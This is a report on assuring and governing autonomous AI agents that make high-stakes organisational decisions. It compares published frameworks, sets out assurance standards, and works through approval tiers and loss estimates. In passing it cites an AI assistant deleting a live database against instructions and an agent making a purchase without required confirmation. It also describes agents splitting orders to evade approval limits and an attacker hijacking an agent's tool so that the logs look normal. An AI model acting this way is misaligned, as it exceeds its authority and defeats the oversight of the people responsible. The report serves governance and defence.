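# Assurance principles for autonomous AI agents in high-stakes organisational decisions

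## What does it mean to assure an AI agent that makes consequential decisions?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Companies and public bodies now give agents work that spends money, affects people's rights or has irreversible results. Governments and advisory firms have published principles for doing this safely. These mostly concern limiting what an agent can reach, having a person approve the serious steps, testing the agent and keeping records. Assurance deals with whether these measures work. It means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system or its governance meets stated criteria.

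Experts do not agree on exactly what counts as an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a practical description. An agent is built around a language model. It has standing instructions that set its role in ordinary language, tools that let it write to a file, update a database or send money, and sometimes a memory of earlier exchanges. Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent plans a series of steps, calls a tool, takes in the result and continues.

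Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses such an agent for its monthly payroll. The agent computes gross and net pay, checks expense claims, compares account details and then pays the staff. Terminal 3 is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use. Other deployers buy their agents from a provider and may see little of how the agents work.

### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's tools and permissions determine its action-space, which is the range of actions it can take. An agent that can only read a customer database has a smaller action-space than one that can change it, and an agent in a sealed test environment has a smaller one than an agent connected to other companies' systems. Computer-use agents, which operate a screen and browser as a person would, have a very large action-space because they do not depend on specially built connections.

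Autonomy is the degree to which an agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, without instructions or approval for each step. An agent can have high autonomy even if its action-space is small. IMDA gives the example of a software-engineering agent that can choose which files to search and read to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything. Another version of the agent can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that make a mistake more damaging, and autonomy among those that make one more likely.

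Human involvement is one of the two main influences on autonomy, along with how detailed the instructions are. IMDA describes four levels of it.

| Level | When a person steps in |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | A person reviews and approves every action. |
| Agent and human collaborate | The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment or writing to a database. The person can pause it or take over at any time. |
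| Agent operates, human approves | The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a preset amount. |
| Agent operates, human observes | The agent needs no approval during the task, though people may audit its actions afterwards. |

Changing a single number, the approval threshold, could move a payroll agent down this table. If a manager approves every transfer, the agent and the human collaborate. If the manager approves only transfers above $10,000, the agent operates and the human approves. If the threshold is higher than the largest transfer the company ever makes, the human merely observes, whatever the arrangement is called in the written policy.

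### High-stakes decisions

A high-stakes decision is one whose error would cause serious harm or loss, or could not easily be reversed. Either is enough. IMDA's case studies and examples supply one from each of four fields:

- In hiring, the recruitment software company X0PA sells agents that score and rank candidates. They can misread an unusual career path, so recruiters keep the shortlisting and the final choice.
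- In credit, Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, but does not let them make credit decisions.
- In payments, Terminal 3's agent handles salaries and bank details, and money sent to the wrong account may be hard to get back.
- In health, an agent that books a medical appointment on the wrong date may affect the patient's outcome.

A list of an agent's tools is not enough to show whether its decisions are consequential. In the medical case, the agent does much the same thing as when it schedules meetings, which IMDA elsewhere uses as an example of an easily reversed action, but the medical setting makes it dangerous. An agent can also influence a decision without making the final choice. X0PA's agents do not hire anyone, but if a recruiter reads only the top of a ranked list, the ranking determines most of the rejections.

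### Governance, control and assurance

Governance sets the rules for an agent and assigns responsibilities. Control enforces those rules through measures that prevent, detect or correct unwanted actions. Assurance uses evidence to show that the rules and controls work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) makes similar distinctions in its professional glossary, which defines assurance as a statement meant to raise confidence, based on comparison with established criteria.

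Terminal 3's payroll illustrates the difference between governance, control and assurance. The human resources director governs the agent by issuing a digital credential before each monthly run. The credential fixes which employee records the agent may use, which expense claims it may accept and the most it may transfer in total. Control comes from a secure area of the hardware, which checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The system also writes every step, including the blocked ones, to a log that Terminal 3 describes as tamper-proof. The log is useful for assurance, but someone must also attempt a payment over the ceiling, see whether the block holds and report the result. The case study describes the design but reports no such test.

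Many people use "assurance" more loosely than this. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the term covers ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. The firm that builds or deploys a system can do this work itself. The government counted more than 524 companies in the British market and admitted that the quality of what they sell is unclear.

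### What an assurance engagement contains

Accountants have a stricter notion, the assurance engagement, which is a formal assignment in which an independent practitioner tests a subject against criteria and reports a conclusion to others. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard for assurance outside financial audits, requires that the conclusion be designed to raise the confidence of someone other than the party responsible for the subject. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which wrote the international standard, lists five elements of an engagement: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written conclusion.

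Suppose a company's board wants to know whether a payroll agent has kept to its limits. The managers who run the agent are the responsible party, the board is the intended user, and an outside firm is the practitioner. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, confirms that management and board can count as separate parties even within one organisation. The subject matter might be the controls over payments from January to June. The practitioner must be able to identify the subject matter and measure it consistently.

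Criteria are the benchmarks for that measurement, and they are hard to get right. The IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that different practitioners in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. "The agent acts responsibly" is not reliable in this sense. "No transfer above $10,000 leaves the account without a named manager's recorded approval" is much more reliable, but it may still be incomplete, because an agent could split one large transfer into several small ones without breaking the rule.

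Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and having more of it may not make up for poor quality. The IAASB generally rates what practitioners observe directly above what they learn by asking, and a record made at the time above a later recollection. If a payroll agent has a control that blocks excessive payments, watching it stop one is therefore much stronger evidence than a manager's statement that it would.

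An assurance conclusion can provide either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion that the company has complied with the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has not complied. Limited assurance ranges from just enough to raise the intended users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount to just below reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because practitioners test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

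Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a deployer with vague criteria cannot fix the problem by asking for the weaker conclusion.

The IAASB also excludes consulting from the definition. A consultant's work is generally for the client's benefit alone, and a report on it should not use the word "assurance" in a way that might mislead readers. This matters for AI agents because the same firms often sell both services. PwC, for example, offers audit, assurance and consulting. A firm's advice on how to govern agents may be good, but giving advice does not test anything.

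### The three lines

Several groups inside an organisation may examine the same agent, and some are more independent of it than others. The IIA (2020) sorts these groups in its Three Lines Model. The first line is the business that runs the agent, which stays responsible for managing the agent's risks no matter who else checks them. The second line is made up of risk, compliance and security specialists, who monitor and challenge the business. They are still part of management and, in the IIA's view, never fully independent of it, even when they report directly to the board.

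Internal audit is the third line. It answers to the board and may give either limited or reasonable assurance. It must also stay out of the decisions it examines. If an audit team takes over the approval of an agent's payments, it can no longer give independent assurance on those approvals, and the board has to get that assurance from someone else. External assurers are outside the three lines. A company brings them in because a law or regulator calls for it, or because its managers or board want a further check.

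The lines are roles, and one person can hold more than one. In a small company, the engineer who builds an agent may also monitor its risks, so there is very little challenge to their work until someone from outside reviews it.

### Why agents strain methods built for static software

AI agents are poorly suited to the approach an assurer can usually take with conventional software, which is to read the documentation, test a sample of cases and expect the program to behave the same way until someone changes it.

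One difficulty is that agents act on their decisions. A person can correct a mistake in a draft before it has any effect, but an agent's mistake may already be an order or a payment, and later steps can build on it. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that leads a supply-chain agent to reorder far too much. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list real cases in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the required user confirmation. Periodic reviews can document losses like these but come too late to prevent them.

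Agents also vary from one run to the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 attempt each task in a set of ordinary computer tasks ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times. The other 42% or so were solved on some attempts and failed on others, so a single test of any of them could have come out either way. Switching off the randomness in how the model picks its words does not reliably help. When the researchers did this with three smaller models, two became more consistent and one became less consistent.

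An agent that repeats a task may take its actions in a different order as well as reach a different result. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but to take them in a different order, which the researchers say complicates compliance auditing. For example, if a rule requires an agent to check a customer's identity before issuing a refund, an agent that checks afterwards has taken both actions but broken the rule. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable overall.

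A new model, a reworded instruction or a different tool can each change what an agent does, even if nobody intended it. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models gave noticeably different results when the same request was reworded, while most coped well with changes to the format of their tools. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the computer environment, the share of tasks that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%. The two other models they tested showed no significant drop. IMDA lists model updates and tool modifications as triggers for a fresh review, but suggests that small refinements to a prompt can go through a lighter one. That may be too lenient given the effect of rewording in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, though those tests reworded individual requests and not an agent's standing instructions.

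Deloitte's *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem* argues that assurance must become continuous and rely on telemetry, the records a system collects automatically while an agent runs. Deloitte sells assurance and offers no data on whether continuous checking catches more failures. It also concedes that no method for assuring agents has been universally adopted.

Under the IAASB's framework, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period the practitioner examined, and doesn't cover whether the process will keep working. That is tolerable for payroll software that changes once a year. But if a provider replaces an agent's model in July, a clean report on January to June describes a system the company no longer runs.

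## What principles do governments and advisory firms recommend?

Assurance requires criteria, and a deployer looking for them will probably start with a published set of principles for AI agents. Several sets appeared between late 2025 and late 2026. They recommend many of the same measures but differ on whether agents should do high-stakes work at all, and they rarely include numbers.

### Singapore's framework

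Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026. The voluntary framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Teo's ministry (MDDI) called it guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA's text mostly lists things that organisations "should consider". The framework sets no penalties and no test that a deployer must pass.

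The framework has four dimensions:

1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. The deployer first asks whether the task suits an agent, since a fixed workflow is sometimes better, and then limits the agent's tools, data and permissions.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. The deployer divides responsibilities among its leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and settles obligations with suppliers by contract. It also chooses checkpoints, the points at which the agent must stop until a person approves.
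3. Implement technical controls and processes. The deployer builds limits into the system, tests the agent, releases it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
4. Enable end-user responsibility. People who deal with an agent should know that it is one and whom to contact if it fails. Staff who use agents in their own work also need training.

The deployer is supposed to repeat these steps. If monitoring turns up something unusual, the deployer should reassess the risks. Some risk will remain after all the controls are in place, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide how much it can tolerate, so two companies could follow the framework equally closely and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

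IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The four dimensions stayed the same. Most of the changes were additions:

- The risk assessment now covers the complexity of the system and the use of agents from outside suppliers.
- A new passage deals with risks that arise between agents. For example, rival companies' pricing agents might settle on higher prices without any instruction to collude.
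- The advice on controls now distinguishes rules built into the system from instructions in a prompt, and prefers the former for riskier actions.
- Deployers should define which changes to an agent trigger a new review.
- Deployers should track the override rate, which is the share of an agent's proposed actions that human reviewers reject or change, and how long reviewers take.
- A longer passage on lost skills warns that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks on which new staff learn, so that eventually nobody may be able to do the work by hand.

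The override rate and review time are the most useful of these to an assurer, because anyone with access to the records can calculate them. IMDA does not say what level of either should cause concern. The passage on lost skills matters because switching off a faulty payroll agent is a poor safeguard if no one at the company can still run the payroll.

### Advice from audit and consulting firms

*Agentic AI from principles to practice*, a 2026 guide for senior executives from the international audit and advisory network Forvis Mazars, sorts the risks of agents into five areas. Authority is the risk that an agent takes a wrong action that no one can reverse, or finds a damaging shortcut to its goal. Access is the risk that it has more permissions than its role requires, which an attacker could exploit. Anchoring is the risk that the information and memory behind its decisions are wrong, out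 of date or tampered with. Accountability is the risk that an action passes through so many agents and suppliers that nobody knows who should fix a failure. Affordability is the risk that an agent loops, retries and delegates, which can run up a large bill before anyone notices.

Forvis Mazars then applies its nine existing principles for responsible AI to agents: fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, human oversight and control, data governance, security, sustainability, and safety and robustness. Some of them change a good deal. Fairness now covers the whole workflow as well as the final output, because small biases at successive steps can add up. For example, an agent that handles complaints might answer everyone by the same rules but still repeatedly put one group at the back of the queue. The firm also argues that agents work too fast for people to approve every step,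 so people should mainly set boundaries, monitor the system and be able to pause it or shut it down.

Twelve operating steps are supposed to turn the principles into daily practice:

1. Define the agent's role, permitted actions and limits.
2. Give it an identity of its own and only the access it needs.
3. Control what information it may retrieve, keep and carry forward.
4. Name owners for its purpose, access, performance and major changes.
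5. Keep records good enough to reconstruct its actions.
6. Monitor it while it runs, and prepare ways to pause it and contain the damage.
7. Decide which actions need approval first, which need live monitoring and which need only a later review.
8. Cap its spending and its use of computing resources.
9. Before launch, assess what its mistakes could do.
10. Test it in realistic conditions, including attempts to manipulate it.
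11. Review, retest and reapprove material changes.
12. Keep reviewing it until it retires, and have someone independent check that the governance works.

The guide's worked example is a purchasing agent that raises orders with approved suppliers. Without clear thresholds, the agent can split a large purchase into small ones and avoid review, just as a payroll agent could split a transfer. The guide also includes a self-assessment grid with five levels of maturity, from "ad hoc" to "leading". A low-risk assistant can run under fairly basic governance, but an agent that acts across live systems needs much more.

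Forvis Mazars gives reasons for each of its twelve steps but no results from companies that took them. The figures it quotes are about demand and worry. For example, only 18% of respondents in one survey were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. This low confidence is a reason to want better controls, but it is not evidence that the twelve steps would help. At the end of the guide, the firm offers to help with such controls.

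Other firms' lists are shorter. Deloitte's *Deploying AI Agents You Can Trust* recommends four controls: tie an agent's authority to the quality of its data, manage its memory, keep tamper-proof records of its decisions, and check its inputs, with an automatic pause when errors spike. The first control differs most from the other lists. For example, Deloitte would let an agent pay a supplier's invoice automatically, up to a certain amount, when the invoice, purchase order and delivery record all match. If the company's records show several bank accounts for the supplier, the agent may only draft the payment. Deloitte claims the four controls materially reduce risk but reports no measurements.

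### Security agencies, the World Economic Forum and a legal columnist

The strictest advice comes from cybersecurity agencies. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They told organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their guide covers risk ownership, human approval and audit as well as security. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a paper from July, still described Singapore's framework as the only one dedicated to agents, which is defensible only if the agencies' guide is treated as security guidance and not as governance.

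The agencies think more about attackers than the other publishers do. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. The scenario shows a weakness in any list of principles that relies heavily on records, because even a complete log can be misleading.

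ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend restricting agents to low-risk work, but they also explain how people should approve high-impact actions. These recommendations are consistent if approval is required whenever an agent would go beyond its low-risk task. The agencies want systems that cannot move from approved low-risk work into riskier activity on their own, and they say that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide when approval is necessary.

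The agencies disagree with Singapore. IMDA presents Terminal 3's payroll agent as a high-stakes use made safe by good controls, but a company that followed the agencies' advice would not let an agent pay salaries at all. The publishers have different priorities, as the agencies protect critical infrastructure and defence, while MDDI says that Singapore wants guardrails that leave space for innovation. Neither side gives failure rates that could settle the disagreement. The agencies do not seem to be relaxing their advice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian edition of the joint guide, still contained the restriction after an update in September. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the British agency urged isolated test environments, oversight and tight access controls for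 agents.

The World Economic Forum, working with the consultancy Capgemini, has moved from classifying agents to authorising them. Its *AI Agents in Action* (2025) classified agents by role, autonomy, predictability and context, and recommended more governance for riskier ones. An accompanying article (World Economic Forum, 2025) compared a robot vacuum cleaner, which has some autonomy but little authority, with an AI personal assistant, which needs much more scrutiny because it can reach sensitive data on several platforms.

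The World Economic Forum's playbook *AI Agents in Action* (May 2026) introduces a written authorisation called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Its seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, its operating context, its authority, the controls that enforce its limits, the test evidence, monitoring and incidents, and the sign-offs. Each deployment needs its own profile, so a company that uses one agent in two workflows would fill in two. Named people must own five decisions: defining the agent's role, granting it authority, accepting the risk, supervising its consequential actions and approving material changes. The first section is not complete until the agent's mission, limits, escalation triggers and named owner have formal approval.

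In *The AI Law Professor*, a Thomson Reuters column about legal work, Tom Martin proposes four principles: transparency, autonomy, reliability and visibility. Autonomy here means matching the agent's independence to the risk of the work. Visibility is unusual because it concerns what the agent can see, not what people can see of the agent. Martin imagines a law firm whose research agent has ignored case law from certain jurisdictions for three months because of a setting no one knew about. Every step in the agent's log would look correct, and the firm could discover the gap only by asking which sources the agent had never searched. Martin wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 and believed that true agents did not exist yet. That belief is out of date, but the point about visibility still stands.

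### Where the lists agree

The table compares five of these sets. It leaves out the World Economic Forum's playbook, which is mainly a form for recording decisions about such measures. "Partly" means the publisher covers only some of the measure, or mentions it for another purpose.

| Measure | IMDA | Forvis Mazars | ASD's ACSC and partners | Deloitte | Martin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
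| Named owner | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traceability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to stop the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Checks on the agent's information | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost limits | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
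| Fairness across a workflow | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Keeping staff skills | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The sources agree less on ownership than on the other common measures. IMDA allocates responsibilities to teams and would allow an agent's identity to be tied to a department or even a supervising agent. Deloitte wants owners for data and memory. Only Forvis Mazars and the World Economic Forum, in its playbook, ask for named owners for every use of an agent. Ownership is also difficult to apply when agents from different organisations deal with each other. *Governance by Design* (2026), an academic comparison of five governance texts, finds that Singapore's division of roles among boards, executives and product teams does not carry over to networks of agents that no single organisation runs.

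Organisations recommend cost limits for different reasons. Forvis Mazars recommends capping spending because a runaway agent is expensive. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend limiting an agent's resource use partly to disrupt attacks.

Other publications recommend much the same measures. *Chatbot-only governance is over*, Holt's article for the British computing society BCS, lists identity controls, approval gates, monitoring and rapid shutdown. This agreement is weaker evidence that the measures work than independent findings would be, because the publishers draw on one another. IMDA takes its distinction between action-space and autonomy from the World Economic Forum and recommends further reading from Deloitte and EY. The World Economic Forum cites Singapore's framework in turn.

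### What would count as a breach?

One way to test a principle is to ask what evidence would convince an inspector that a deployer had broken it. For example, a purchasing agent might be allowed to order from approved suppliers, up to £5,000 an order.

An order for £6,000 is a clear breach of the agent's authority. Giving the agent a permission it doesn't need is also a breach, at least where the deployer has promised to give it only the access it needs. For example, the deployer has broken the principle if the agent can edit suppliers' bank details but never needs to for its work, even if nothing has gone wrong.

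An inspector can check ownership by asking who may change the £5,000 limit. The deployer fails if nobody knows, or if the person named has left or did not know they were responsible for the limit.

To check traceability, the inspector should choose some orders from the suppliers' invoices and look for them in the agent's log. An order missing from the log is a breach, and an inspector who started with the log would never find it.

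An organisation breaks the principle of testing if its agent now runs on a newer model than the one in the test report. To check that people can stop the agent, someone has to tell it to stop. If the agent places another order afterwards, or if the only employee who can stop it is on holiday, the safeguard has failed.

Monitoring and human oversight are harder to judge because a lack of alerts or overrides is ambiguous. A month without alerts could mean that the agent behaved well or that the alarm was broken. Staff can check by attempting a harmless but forbidden action and seeing whether anyone responds. IMDA treats a low override rate as a possible sign that reviewers are approving everything without thought, but a very reliable agent would also produce a low rate. The World Economic Forum suggests regular exercises using cases whose correct answer is already known, which can show more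 directly than the override rate whether reviewers approve orders they should reject.

Some principles are difficult to test even this way. Forvis Mazars wants leaders to understand how an agent's reasoning led to its decision, and Martin wants developers to display that reasoning. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not accurately explain why it acted, so a deployer could keep all of it and still not know the reason for an order. Fairness across a workflow can in principle be tested by comparing how groups fare at each step, but someone must first decide how large a difference is acceptable. Forvis Mazars prohibits "unjustified disadvantage" but does not set that threshold.

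### Are the principles too vague to fail?

Critics object that lists like these are so general that almost any company could claim to follow them. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) makes a version of this objection, calling international AI standards and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) "intentionally high-level". They do not specify where a system should check an approval threshold, how it should block an unsafe action, or what evidence it must keep so that someone can replay a disputed action. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) similarly observes that such frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, describe what organisations should govern but not how to implement that governance.

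The objection applies less to the lists written for agents, some of which are quite specific. IMDA advises deployers to block a forbidden tool at the tool itself instead of telling the agent not to use it. ASD's ACSC and its partners call for identity and permission to be checked afresh at every request, and say no agent should be able to alter its own logs. An inspector could find a company in breach of any of these. But the same publishers also ask for oversight that is "meaningful" or "proportionate", and a company can apply those words to almost any arrangement. Even the agencies' strict rule depends on what a deployer chooses to call low-risk.

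A deployer can make a general principle testable by adding a threshold and an owner. The World Economic Forum concedes that its own guidelines would "remain open to interpretation" without some mechanism for this, and it offers the authorisation profile as that mechanism. The seventh of Forvis Mazars's steps, on deciding which actions need approval, is nearly impossible to fail as written. A deployer could turn it into this rule: "The head of purchasing must approve any order above £5,000, and any set of orders to one supplier that exceeds £5,000 within seven days." Anyone with the order records and the approvals could then find a breach, including an attempt to avoid the limit by splitting a purchase.

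A numerical threshold makes the rule precise, but does not make it a good one. The deployer chooses the number, and one that chose £5 million would have an equally precise rule and no recorded breaches. An assurer who tests only against the deployer's own thresholds can conclude that the deployer kept its rules, but can say little about whether they were strict enough. Singapore's framework does not solve this problem, because it also lets the deployer decide how much residual risk is tolerable.

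The publishers also have little evidence about results. IMDA collected feedback and case studies from companies, and the World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews. These sources can show that a measure is practical, but showing that it reduces losses would require a comparison with similar deployers that did not use it. Academic proposals have the same limitation, as some researchers acknowledge. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) builds its framework on transparency, accountability and trustworthiness and applies it to an agent that answers customers' emails. The paper states that this example is an illustration, not a production deployment or an empirical evaluation.

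## How much authority should an agent get, and who answers for it?

Published principles mostly leave the thresholds to the deployer, so each organisation has to decide what an agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what is off limits. It can do this in five steps:

1. List every action the agent could take with its tools and permissions, including those nobody intends it to take.
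2. Score each action by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it first.
3. Assign each action to a tier, which fixes how much the agent may do alone.
4. Judge the residual risk that the controls leave.
5. Name the person who accepts that risk.

Severity depends on the setting as well as the action. IMDA suggests asking how much error the field tolerates, how many business processes rely on the agent, and whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems. A technically simple action may still be hard to undo if it creates an obligation to someone else, such as a contract or a sale. For example, cancelling an order that a supplier has accepted may require the supplier's consent.

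IMDA also asks how likely a mistake is. Besides autonomy, the factors that make mistakes more likely are harder tasks, exposure to the open web, several interacting agents, and an outside supplier's agent whose workings the deployer cannot see. Attacks need to be assessed separately, because an error rate from ordinary use is a poor guide to what happens when someone is trying to cause errors. IMDA recommends assessing them through threat modelling, which means working out the specific sequences of actions an attacker might use.

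### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, the company scored every type of ticket for severity, reversibility and feasibility of human review, and sorted the types into three tiers.

| Share of tickets | Risk | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms the proposed fix. A reviewer audits a sample biweekly. |
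| 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix. A qualified engineer must approve it before anything happens. |
| 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. |

For each first-tier ticket, the system records how the agent classified the request and how confident it was, so the auditor has something to check. Dayos says it may open parts of the third tier to the agent once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have worked in live use.

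The change took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. IMDA's account of the case includes no error rate or audit findings, so it shows that tiering is practical but not that it prevents harm.

The scheme's three questions don't cover how often the agent is wrong, so an agent that mishandled one password reset in three would get the same tier as one that mishandled one in a thousand. The agent also judges each ticket's urgency and complexity itself. If it mistakes a change of permissions for a routine access request, a ticket it should not act on ends up in the automated tier. Password resets are also only partly reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it again, but the impostor may already have read the employee's email by the next audit.

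### MSD and Bank of Singapore

Dayos sorts actions, whereas the pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent may do, what data it can see and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick, light review. Those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and those higher up go to the company's enterprise architects, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels and is building software that checks actions against policy as the agent runs. It will not enable higher autonomy until that software is in place.

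A company with hundreds of agents can hardly examine each one in depth, so it makes sense to sort them into levels. But a single level can hide a lot of variation, since an agent that mostly answers questions might have one permission that lets it do serious damage. A company could first sort its agents to decide which need close attention, then score the individual actions of those that do.

Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the banking group OCBC, does not allow its source-of-wealth agents to decide whether to accept a client, extend credit or assign a risk rating. The agents draft memos from tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it.

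The bank has people review the agents' assessment of the documents as well as the final memo. The earlier review matters because someone who reads only a well-written memo will not notice a property deed that the agents overlooked. Letting agents draft is less dangerous than letting them decide, but an error in the draft can still make the final decision wrong.

### A purchasing agent with a £10,000 limit

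Consider an agent that raises purchase orders with approved suppliers, up to £10,000 an order. Its deployer might score its possible actions as follows.

| Action | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Can a person review it first? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare suppliers and draft an order | Low | Yes | Yes | Agent acts alone |
| Raise an order up to £10,000 | Moderate | Partly | Yes, but there are 2,000 a month | Agent acts alone, within limits |
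| Raise an order above £10,000 | High | Partly | Yes | Person approves |
| Add a supplier to the approved list | High | Partly | Yes | Person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Rarely, once money has moved | Yes | Closed to the agent |

Dayos's criteria would require approval for the smaller orders too, because they are only partly reversible. A company that lets the agent raise them alone accepts more risk than those criteria allow, presumably because reviewing 2,000 orders a month is expensive.

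An agent could also get around the £10,000 limit by splitting orders, a risk Forvis Mazars warns about. If a department needs equipment costing £48,000, the agent can raise five orders of £9,600, each within the limit. It may do this without any bad intent, because its goal is to get the equipment quickly and it has found that small orders go through while large ones wait.

The limit therefore has to be cumulative as well. If the company also requires approval once orders to one supplier exceed £25,000 in 30 days, the agent can place two orders of £9,600 but needs approval for the third, which would bring the total to £28,800. The agent can still commit £19,200 without review. A lower cumulative limit would reduce that sum but interrupt more legitimate repeat orders.

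The period should be rolling. If the total resets each calendar month, the agent could place two orders on 31 January and two more on 1 February, committing £38,400 in two days. It could also spread the purchase over five suppliers, so the company needs a total for each department or project too. If several agents can buy things, the totals must cover all of them. This assumes that the limits are built into the purchasing system and not just written in the agent's instructions.

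### Estimating the residual risk

Once the limits are set, the company can estimate what the remaining mistakes will cost. Suppose the agent raises 2,000 orders a month, 0.5% of them are wrong, the average wrong order is worth £4,000, and the company cannot recover 20% of the money:

- 2,000 × 0.5% = 10 wrong orders
- 10 × £4,000 = £40,000 in wrong orders
- £40,000 × 20% = £8,000 lost each month

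The company can compare this with the cost of more control. If a person needed five minutes to check each order, checking 2,000 orders would take about 167 hours and, at £40 an hour, cost nearly £6,700 a month. Checking every order would therefore pay for itself only if reviewers prevented more than about 83% of the losses. It is doubtful that people catch that many errors, so that assumption would need its own evidence.

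The £8,000 is an average, so it doesn't show rare large losses. A second agent might make no ordinary mistakes but carry a 1 in 120 chance each month that an attacker uses it to send 100 orders of £9,600 to a fraudulent supplier. That attack would cost £960,000, which also averages out to £8,000 a month.

The first agent's losses are a routine expense, but the second agent's could ruin a small company. That risk is also much harder to notice in advance. The company would have about a 90% chance of running the second agent for a full year without a loss, and might well then conclude that it was the safer of the two.

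The calculation for the first agent also treats its mistakes as unrelated. But one wrong entry in the supplier database could make hundreds of orders wrong in the same week. A deployer should therefore estimate the worst plausible month as well as the average one. If the £10,000 per-order limit is the only limit, 2,000 orders could commit as much as £20 million. A cap on the agent's total daily spending reduces that figure, even if nobody knows how likely the worst case is.

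Someone must then decide whether to accept the risk. IMDA's rule of thumb for permissions is that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The same reasoning could apply to accepting risk. A purchasing manager who can approve up to £50,000 should not be able to accept a possible loss of £960,000 on the company's behalf, so that decision belongs to a finance director or the board.

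### Adjusting authority as evidence comes in

Tiers and limits stay the same until someone changes them. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a mathematical model that adjusts an AI system's authority continually. The organisation starts with probabilities for the hidden conditions it may be facing, such as a calm or a falling market, and updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. At each decision it has two recommendations, one from the AI and one from a reference process that it has validated independently. It then acts on a weighted average of the two:

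decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α is the AI's authority, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). For example, if the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares, the reference process recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund puts 50% into shares.

The model chooses α to maximise the following score, added up over time with later periods counting for less:

score = expected return − operational risk − (α × Belief-at-Risk) − departure from the reference − cost of intervention

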